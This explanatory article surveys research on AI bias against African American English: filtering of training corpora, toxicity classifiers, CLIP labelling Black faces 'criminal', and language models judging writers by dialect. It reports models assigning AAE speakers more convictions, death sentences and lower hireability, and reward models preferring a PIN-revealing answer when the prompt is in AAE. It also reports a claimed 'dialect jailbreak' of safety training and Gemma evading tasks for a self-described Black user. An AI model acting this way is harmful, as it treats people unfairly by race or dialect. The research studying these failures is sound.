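Better labels also can't supply missing context. A classifier that never flags the n-word with "-a" will miss cases in which a white user directs the word at a Black user as an insult. To distinguish these cases from inoffensive uses, it would need information about the people in the conversation.

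### Perspective's closure and its successors

At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it. It is due to close on December 31, 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and the company won't help users move to another one.

Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, both of which researchers had built by searching for abuse. In a random sample of tweets, the correlation was only 0.06.

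In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders can't determine why Perspective flags AAE too often. Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or how they labelled the text, and it retrained the model without announcing every change. Developers also used Perspective to filter language models' training text, so its errors could affect those models too.

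Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a model from the same developer, gave AAE an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as mainstream American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high.

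Many sites are turning to language models instead. In a support thread for the forum software Discourse, for example, users who are losing Perspective are advised to switch to them. Some moderation models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as part of their input, so a site could write one that allows friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. But in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models also rated AAE speakers as more toxic.

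Models built for moderation aren't necessarily better at recognising reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared them with general-purpose language models and found large differences within both groups. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o did best, while Gemma 2 was one of the weakest systems overall. Among the moderation models, ShieldGemma did best and WildGuard did worst. The same reclaimed slur could therefore stay up on one site and be removed from another if the sites use different models.

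## Web text corpora that leave out or misrepresent African American English

Developers use word lists and toxicity classifiers to moderate comments and to choose the text that language models learn from. A training corpus can contain hundreds of billions of words, so developers need software to select the web pages. If that software classifies African American English (AAE) as spam or abuse, the corpus will contain little of the dialect.

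### How a web page gets into a corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. One of the best documented is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google made from the snapshot of April 2019. The usual steps are these, though their order varies and few corpora use them all:

1. A crawler downloads pages, and a program extracts the text.
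2. A language detector discards pages that don't look like English. C4's detector had to be at least 99 percent sure.
3. Simple rules remove menus and fragments. C4 dropped lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences.
4. A blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word.
5. A quality filter scores each page, for example by its resemblance to Wikipedia.
6. A toxicity filter removes pages that a classifier considers abusive.
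7. Deduplication removes repeated text.

Suppose friends discuss a basketball game in AAE on a forum. Their spellings could lower the page's score for English, and the rules would drop any post without a full stop. If one of them used the n-word with a final "-a" in a friendly way, the blocklist would remove the whole page, including everyone else's posts.

### What C4's blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, which was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist removed 8 percent of the documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 21 percent of the text because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into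 largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

A detector that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets classed the documents by dialect. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents classed as African American English (AAE) and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 percent of white-aligned documents. Of the documents that remained, 97.8 percent were classed as white-aligned and 0.07 percent as AAE.

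Even without the blocklist, AAE would make up only about 0.11 percent of documents in C4, so the blocklist is not the main reason AAE is so rare there. Earlier steps may also have removed some AAE, but Dodge and colleagues measured losses by dialect only for the blocklist. The choice of sources also affects how much AAE a corpus contains. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) puts African Americans' representation at 0.05 percent in Wikipedia and 6 percent in news articles, two kinds of text that developers use heavily.

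### Twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same detector on 12 open corpora. They counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most likely of the detector's four categories. The table shows nine of the corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | Classed as AAE | Example of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% | |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% | Falcon |
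| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% | OLMo |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% | GPT-J |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% | T5 |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% | |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.01% | RoBERTa |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% | OpenLlama |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% | |

FineWeb-Edu has the lowest share of African American English (AAE) documents because it keeps only educational text, and Deas and colleagues treated it as a baseline. RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, has the highest. Its share was estimated from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and differs slightly from the 0.39 percent implied by the published counts of 684,099 AAE documents among 176 million.

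Seventeen percent of the documents classed as AAE appear in more than one corpus, so models from different developers may learn from the same few pages. OpenAI and Meta haven't released the training corpora for GPT-4o and Llama 3, so outsiders can't repeat the count for those models.

### What AAE speakers found in the texts

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to judge whether each of 1,054 texts had identifiable features of AAE. The texts came from versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The table compares the raters' judgments with the detector's confidence.

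| Detector's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which raters found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The raters found AAE in fewer than half the texts at every level of detector confidence, and least often at the highest level. A list of rappers with names like "Lil Wayne" can get a very high score, because the detector looks only at individual words. In other corpora, it classed computer code and rows of # signs as AAE. It also mistakes other language varieties for AAE, as it did with a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

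Weighted by the number of documents, the raters confirmed about 42 percent as AAE. If that rate held for all 280,604 documents that the detector classed as AAE in C4, AAE's true share of the corpus's documents would be about 0.03 percent instead of 0.07 percent. But the checks cover only the 60,204 documents to which the detector assigned an AAE probability above 50 percent. For the rest, AAE was the most likely of four categories, but its probability was 50 percent or less.

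The detector also misses AAE written in ordinary words, and it classifies a long article in mainstream English as white-aligned even if the article quotes an AAE speaker at length. If it missed AAE in one in a thousand of C4's other documents, that would add about 365,000 documents, more than it found in total. The published percentages are therefore a rough guide to how rare obvious AAE is, and could be too high or too low by a large factor.

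### Lyrics, advertisements and stereotypes

Even text with real AAE features may not come from AAE speakers. The raters thought 51 percent of the C4 texts with these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of those, 70 percent didn't seem to be written by a person. The others included corporate social media posts, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". Together, the two results imply that only about one in five documents in the checked range both contains AAE and reads like the work of a native speaker. Raters can be wrong about this, though. In an earlier study, raters judged 21 percent of AAE texts by real people to be unnatural or unlikely to be human.

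Song lyrics are another common source. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in C4, and nearly 15 percent in the version without the blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because the collection is incomplete and spellings vary. But some matches may be ordinary eight-token phrases, which would inflate the figure. Lyrics are genuine uses of AAE, but a model that learns the dialect mainly from them sees little of how people talk to a doctor or a colleague.

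The raters also judged whether texts reinforced stereotypes and whether a language model could appropriately produce them. They considered 28.9 percent of the C4 texts inappropriate and 24.5 percent stereotypical. Without the blocklist, both figures were above 40 percent, so the list removed much of what its users wanted it to.

These two judgments are much less reliable than the others. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa:

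κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is how often two raters agree, and c is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.75 for AAE features and 0.62 for native authorship, but only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues left the last two terms undefined to capture personal views, and expected disagreement. The finding that a quarter of the texts reinforce stereotypes is therefore an average of the opinions of three people who didn't agree on which texts did so.

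### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters to see whether they also disadvantage AAE. Some detect English or toxicity, others compare a page with Wikipedia, books or popular web links, and a few rely on a language model's ratings of quality or educational value. The researchers ran them on 235,490 AAE documents from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number of white-aligned ones. On average, 13 of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents lower scores, which makes those documents less likely to be kept. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their standard for good text.

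However, the test included only documents with an AAE probability of at least 80 percent. In C4, raters found AAE features in fewer than a third of such documents. Many of the documents classified as AAE may therefore have been track listings or code, and a filter that rejects those is working as intended. The documents classified as AAE were also shorter on average (510 against 785 in the paper's measure of length), which could affect some filters.

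A second experiment used more reliable examples of AAE, taken from tweets, hip hop lyrics and interviews in CORAAL, the collection of recorded speech used to test speech recognition. Eleven filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This suggests that filters reject everyday AAE less readily than lyrics. But the experiment had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself.

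Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday African American English are rare on the web.

### How much AAE should a corpus contain?

Deas and colleagues compare their percentages with the share of Americans who speak AAE. They cite an estimate that 80 percent of African Americans speak it, or about 10 percent of all Americans. Even the corpus with the most AAE has about a fiftieth of what it would have if it matched the population.

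The comparison is questionable because people who speak AAE don't always write it. They may use mainstream English for a product review, a news article or a legal document, and such texts make up much of the web. They may also shift towards standard forms when talking to a stranger, so *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. The web is also international, and only about half of C4's pages are hosted in the United States.

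Suppose AAE speakers wrote 5 percent of the pages in a corpus, and one in 40 of their pages was mainly in AAE. Pages mainly in AAE would then make up about 0.125 percent of the corpus, close to the figures for RefinedWeb and Dolma, even if no filter discriminated against the dialect. Population share is a better measure of how many people might use AAE with a language model than of how much AAE a fair filter would leave.

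### Black faces and the label "criminal"

Web corpora for image models raise similar questions. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared versions of CLIP trained on two collections of captioned images from Common Crawl, LAION-400M (about 400 million image-caption pairs) and LAION-2B (about 2 billion). CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors and learns to give matching images and sentences similar vectors.

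The researchers showed the models 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the model had to choose between eight captions, which described "a photo of" a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. If sᵢ is the similarity between the portrait and caption i, the probability of that caption is

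pᵢ = exp(100sᵢ) / Σ exp(100sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all eight captions. An advantage of only 0.01 in similarity makes one caption 2.7 times as probable as another, so small differences can decide the label. The table shows how often "criminal" was the top choice. ViT-L-14 is almost three times as large as the other two models.

| Model and training set | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
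|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 400 million | 89% | 63% | 44% | 13% |
| ViT-B-16, 2 billion | 49% | 27% | 33% | 21% |
| ViT-B-32, 400 million | 99% | 89% | 81% | 9% |
| ViT-B-32, 2 billion | 80% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| ViT-L-14, 400 million | 12% | 8% | 21% | 2% |
| ViT-L-14, 2 billion | 77% | 61% | 41% | 23% |

In every row, the model chose "criminal" more often for Black people than for white people of the same gender. The portraits were closely matched in clothing, lighting and expression, so these factors are unlikely to explain the gap.

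The effect of more data is less consistent. Birhane and colleagues emphasise the large model, ViT-L-14, in which the rate for Black men rose by 65 percentage points. That rate fell in both smaller models. The gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B-32 and from 4 to 16 in ViT-L-14, but shrank slightly in ViT-B-16. The gap between Black and white women shrank sharply in both smaller models and barely changed in the large one.

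The models differed in more than the amount of data. Birhane and colleagues note that they couldn't control the batch size (how many examples a model processes at once) or the length of training. They also note that different captions could reverse the results. LAION's creators had loosened their rule for how well a caption must match its image, so the larger set included pairs that the earlier rule would have excluded.

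Hateful captions are a possible cause. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an audit of the captions by some of the same researchers, found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set, according to the Mozilla Foundation. That increase alone is unlikely to have raised the large model's rate for Black men from 12 to 77 percent, especially since the smaller models were trained on the same captions and their rates fell.

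### From corpus to behaviour

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to connect data with model behaviour more directly. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of people throughout LAION-400M. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people who appeared Black was 51 percent higher than in the dataset overall, and the share who appeared white was 22 percent lower.

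The researchers then tested whether such patterns predict what models learn. How often a word such as "sailor" appeared with images of men or women accounted for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in models' gender associations. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The link between crime captions and the "criminal" label for Black faces is therefore plausible but unproven.

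The evidence that training text causes model bias is weaker still. Dodge and colleagues found that a model trained partly on C4 favoured Jewish people over Arabs when answering ambiguous questions, and that C4 used more positive words near "Jewish" than near "Arab", but they stressed that this didn't establish a causal link. Neither they nor Deas and colleagues trained models on different corpora to test the effect of African American English (AAE) in the data. Deas and colleagues write only that scarce or distorted AAE in training data "may" explain why language models misunderstand the dialect or discriminate against its speakers.

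The two versions of C4 are a poor test of how AAE in training data affects a model, because they also differ in their sexual, medical and legal content, and their shares of AAE differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. A better test would train several copies of a model on corpora of the same size and mix of topics, changing only the amount and source of AAE. Researchers could then measure how well each copy interprets AAE and which traits it associates with people who write it. These results might not improve together, since adding thousands of lyrics and imitations could help a model parse the grammar while strengthening its stereotypes.

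Finding enough everyday AAE for such a test would be hard. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, still relied on CORAAL and the tweets used to build the dialect detector. Their version of CORAAL had 272 interviews and 6.5 million characters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the text in C4. Developers could collect more from private conversations or social media, but Deas and colleagues warn that doing so without consent would put speakers' privacy at risk.

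## Language models that judge writers by dialect

Employers, moderators and researchers use language models to assess people from their writing. African American English (AAE) is rare and often distorted in the models' training text. Researchers can test whether a model treats AAE writers worse by giving it the same message in AAE and in another dialect and comparing its answers, without having to trace the influence of the training text.

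### The same message in two dialects

Linguists have long used matched guise experiments, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a mainstream English translation of each, in this case "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence that did not mention race, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of 37 adjectives as the next word.

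For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | mainstream tweet)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the AAE version of a tweet and 1 percent after the mainstream version, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69, so this pair raises the score for "lazy". A positive average across all pairs means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The adjective's overall frequency doesn't affect the score, because it affects both probabilities equally.

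Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with nine wordings of the sentence. They also ran it on tweets in African American English and mainstream English that had unrelated meanings, since two real job applicants rarely write the same thing.

### Stereotypes from the 1930s

The adjectives come from three studies published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, known as the Princeton Trilogy, and a follow-up from 2012. Participants chose from a list the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues compared the participants' choices with the associations of 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

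| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| People describing African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People describing African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, from AAE tweets | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, when the sentence names Black people | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

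The models' associations with AAE were most similar to the human answers from 1933. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and a random ranking averages 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 answers and 0.23 against those from 2012.

The associations were much more favourable when the sentence named Black people directly, as in "The Black person is". For every model except GPT-2, they were more favourable than in any of the human studies. But a favourable description can still be a stereotype. Dunlap and McCoy found that models asked to write in AAE produced stereotyped accounts of African Americans' upbringing in an extremely positive tone.

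Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the associations with AAE are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in an experiment. This comparison is weaker than the one between a single model's responses to the dialect and to the word "Black", because it relies on two methods that measure different things. The participants in 1933 described a group by name, while the association score measures the difference between two dialects.

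### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs that the models associated least with AAE mostly required a university degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the association with AAE accounted for 19 percent of the variation in prestige. The relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, which linked AAE strongly to music and entertainment. The researchers couldn't test it for GPT-4.

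In a third experiment, the tweet was a defendant's only statement in an imaginary trial. The model had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted" or, if the defendant was a murderer, between "life" and "death". Across all the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for AAE and 62.1 percent for mainstream English. The death sentence rate was 27.7 percent for AAE and 22.8 percent for mainstream English. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the results for each model.

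| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, mainstream | Death, AAE | Death, mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The experiment measures the difference between dialects. These percentages don't predict how often a model would convict people in a real trial, because the tweets had nothing to do with crime and the model couldn't decline to answer. The researchers also adjusted for how probable each verdict was when the defendant made no statement, so a "conviction" means that the tweet raised the probability of "convicted" by a larger factor than that of "acquitted".

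Part of that difference comes from subject matter. The gap in death sentences was 3.0 percentage points when the two versions matched in meaning, compared with 8.5 for unrelated tweets. For convictions, the gap was larger for matched tweets (8.5 points) than for unrelated ones (2.7). Two of the smaller models, the base versions of RoBERTa and T5, gave significantly fewer death sentences to AAE speakers.

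### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether two common ways of improving language models, making them larger and training them on people's judgments of their answers, also reduce this bias. They measured stereotype strength as the average association score of the adjectives people chose in 1933 minus the average for the other adjectives.

| Change | Strength, from dialect | Strength, with race named |
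|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest to largest | 0.087 to 0.089 | 0.044 to 0.041 |
| RoBERTa, smaller to larger | 0.118 to 0.166 | −0.058 to −0.090 |
| T5, smallest to largest | 0.005 to 0.113 | 0.088 to −0.091 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which adds human feedback | 0.153 to 0.187 | 0.135 to −0.119 |

A strength of 0.187 means switching from mainstream English to AAE made the stereotypical adjectives about 21 percent more likely relative to the others.

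Larger models were better at predicting AAE text but no less biased against AAE speakers. Hofmann and colleagues describe a clear trend towards stronger stereotypes in larger models. The trend is visible in T5 and RoBERTa, but stereotype strength hardly changed across GPT-2 versions, even though the largest has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Human feedback greatly improved the model's associations with Black people when they were mentioned explicitly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of its top five adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For AAE, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not statistically significant. The increase in stereotype strength for AAE was not significant either. Feedback therefore widened the gap by improving the explicit associations, and there is no good evidence that it worsened the bias against AAE. Attributing these changes to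 feedback assumes that it was the only relevant difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### How preference training scores AAE

Training on human feedback usually has three steps. First, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Next, a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the better answer higher. Finally, the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to African American English, the language model learns to avoid the dialect, even when answers written in it are just as helpful.

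Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with rule-based software. The models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher in AAE.

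All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than the AAE version, even when the prompt was in AAE. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English.

The results differed for 2,365 texts by real AAE speakers, which people had translated into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues attribute this partly to the type of text, since most came from social media and none answered a prompt. But unnatural wording in the software's translations may also have contributed to the change in results. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated a set of translations by one of the two programs at 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

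Preference data could also help reduce the bias. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Nineteen newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote each of 15 short introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for the AAE version.

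| Question | Average gap in points | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 | 9 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 | 9 |

The bias therefore also appears in newer models and in models from more than one developer. The same 19 models, however, rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check and left the response to dialect largely uncorrected.

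The experiment collected more than 144,000 answers, but they concern only 35 pairs of texts by one researcher. Repeating a question measures a model's response to that text more precisely, but doesn't show how the model would respond to other AAE writers.

### Comparing two writers directly

A recruiter may ask a model to rank candidates instead of rating each one separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 translated tweets and had three models rate them for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

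When the models rated each tweet alone, they generally gave the AAE version lower ratings for positive traits and higher ratings for negative ones. The gap for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while the gap for determination was below 0.2. Most of the gaps widened when the models rated the two versions together, with an average increase of 52 percent in DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this effect.

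The design may exaggerate how much dialect would affect hiring. The two tweets say the same thing, so they give a model little except dialect to compare, whereas real candidates also differ in experience and in what they write.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which tweet was in AAE, which increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 in side-by-side ratings. The researchers present this result as contrary to Hofmann's finding that direct mentions of race produce favourable answers. But the two experiments are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named Black people without showing any AAE, while the later study both named the dialect and showed it.

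### Sounding Black and saying so

Race can also affect how a model treats its user. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said he was a Black man and a sales executive, while in others he gave no biography but wrote the instruction in AAE.

One of the models, Gemma, more often failed to complete the task when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. Most of the failures disappeared with the AAE instruction.

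Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that AAE gets past the model's safety training, but leaving out the biography could account for almost the whole drop in evasions. In their control condition, a plain instruction in mainstream English without a biography produced 95 evasions, compared with 116 for AAE, also without a biography, and 630 for the user who said he was Black. The AAE condition used only one instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may not hold for other AAE writing.

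The models' answers were more negative in tone for the AAE instruction than for the mainstream one, but by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest result is that the user's stated race changed how often the model cooperated on the same task.

### Continuing AAE in mainstream English

A model that edits or continues someone's writing can replace their dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 AAE tweets and their translations into mainstream English. The researchers split each text in two and measured which ending was more predictable to the models.

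On average, mainstream endings were more predictable than AAE endings for all six models, even after an AAE beginning. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", had the strongest effect, followed by habitual "be" and similar markers. Among posts whose sentiment label stayed the same when software reworded the AAE, between 13 and 48 percent received a different label in mainstream English, depending on the model.

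The preference for mainstream endings may arise partly because Google's Gemini wrote the mainstream translations, and language models tend to predict machine-written text more easily than people's tweets. The researchers also asked the models to choose between the two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, though, the models' choices varied more than the predictability scores did. Gemma chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 63 percent of the time in the main test, but 43 percent on a later set of tweets.

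### Is the bias specific to AAE?

To check whether a model might respond badly to any nonstandard English, Hofmann and colleagues ran their test on Appalachian English, Indian English and text with noise such as misspellings. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from mainstream English could adequately explain the stereotypes.

Kondapally and colleagues cite a study by Bui and colleagues in which models described speakers of some German dialects more negatively than speakers of standard German. So models could have a general bias against dialects as well as stereotypes specific to AAE.

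### Register and social convention

Another possible explanation is register, the level of formality that suits a situation. Many people consider "I'm finna go" unprofessional in a cover letter, and a model that answers "no" when asked whether the tone is professional may be describing that convention accurately. Törnberg replies that AAE is rule-governed and that the penalty has no linguistic basis, but what readers consider professional depends on convention rather than grammar.

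The largest gaps were in judgments about style, which suggests that register explains part of the result. In Törnberg's experiment, the gaps were largest for professional tone and education, and much smaller for intelligence and self-discipline. Kondapally and colleagues found the largest gaps for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication.

The translated tweets make it hard to separate register from dialect. The translators changed informal spellings such as "cus" to "because", and in one pair they replaced the n-word with "guy". They also made mistakes, such as translating "finna" ("about to") as "finally".

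However, register doesn't explain why a model would associate someone who tweets about a bad dream with being dirty or lazy. Hofmann and colleagues also tested published English sentences to which software had added AAE grammar, but no slang or informal spelling. For GPT-3.5, stereotype strength rose from 0.072 with one AAE feature per sentence to 0.174 with at least three, so grammar alone was enough to produce the stereotypes.

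A model that completes "A person who says this tends to be" may also be predicting what other people would write, in which case its answer reflects a prejudice in society. That possibility matters for explaining the result, but it matters less to a job applicant, because a hiring tool that repeats other people's prejudice still lowers the applicant's score.

### Real and artificial AAE

Several of these studies used AAE written by researchers or software. Artificial AAE can pack too many dialect features into a sentence or combine them in ways no speaker would, and this unnatural wording might itself affect a model's output.

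The objection is strongest for the reward models, whose consistent preference for mainstream English disappeared when the AAE came from real speakers. It also applies to Törnberg's texts and to the single instruction that Haq and Saldías used. It is weaker against the main results of Hofmann and of Kondapally and colleagues, who took their AAE from real tweets.

Artificial text can understate the bias as well as exaggerate it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two studies in which dialect had smaller effects with artificial text than with real AAE. A better test would pair cover letters or work messages by AAE speakers with versions the same people wrote in mainstream English at the same level of formality.

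### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Kondapally and colleagues found that this reduced the gaps in side-by-side ratings, and in separate ratings for several traits, but the effect depended on the instruction's wording and varied between runs.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits, though the article gives conflicting lists of which ones. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Training a model to give equal ratings in one task therefore didn't reliably make it fair in a closely related one.

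Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, without retraining it. In each layer, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computed the difference between the lists for the AAE and mainstream versions of 7,000 tweets. The average difference gives a direction, v, that points from mainstream English towards AAE. They then added a multiple of it in the four layers that seemed to affect the choice of dialect most:

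h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength and w is the weight of the layer. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning.

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 45% | 58% |
| Phi-3 | 33% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 44% | 51% | 66% |
| Gemma-3 | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41% | 54% | 65% |

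Steering worked better than fine-tuning in every model, and also better than prompting. It barely changed how often the models continued mainstream English in mainstream English. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered endings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered ending a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases. They flagged 5 percent of steered endings as exaggerated, compared with 35 percent of unsteered ones.

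Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent between the dialects, but the researchers didn't test whether it changed judgments of a writer's character or suitability for a job. A model could continue AAE text fluently and still rate AAE speakers as less suitable for a job.

AAE speakers may not always want a model to answer in their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

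## Language models that assess job applicants by name

Almost every job application includes a name, whereas an employer may never see the applicant write in African American English (AAE). Researchers test hiring models with matched résumés that differ in the applicant's name, as economists once tested employers. Models consistently rated AAE writers as less employable in the dialect experiments, but in the name experiments some models favour white applicants, some favour Black applicants, and many show no clear gap.

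### When people do the screening

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 6.5 percent of applicants with Black names. The rate for white names was 3.2 percentage points higher, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.67.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points after accounting for employer and occupation.

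### Names in word vectors

Before chat models existed, researchers looked for racial associations in word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured whether names were closer to pleasant words, such as "love", or to unpleasant ones, such as "hatred". The calculation has two steps:

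association of a name = average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words

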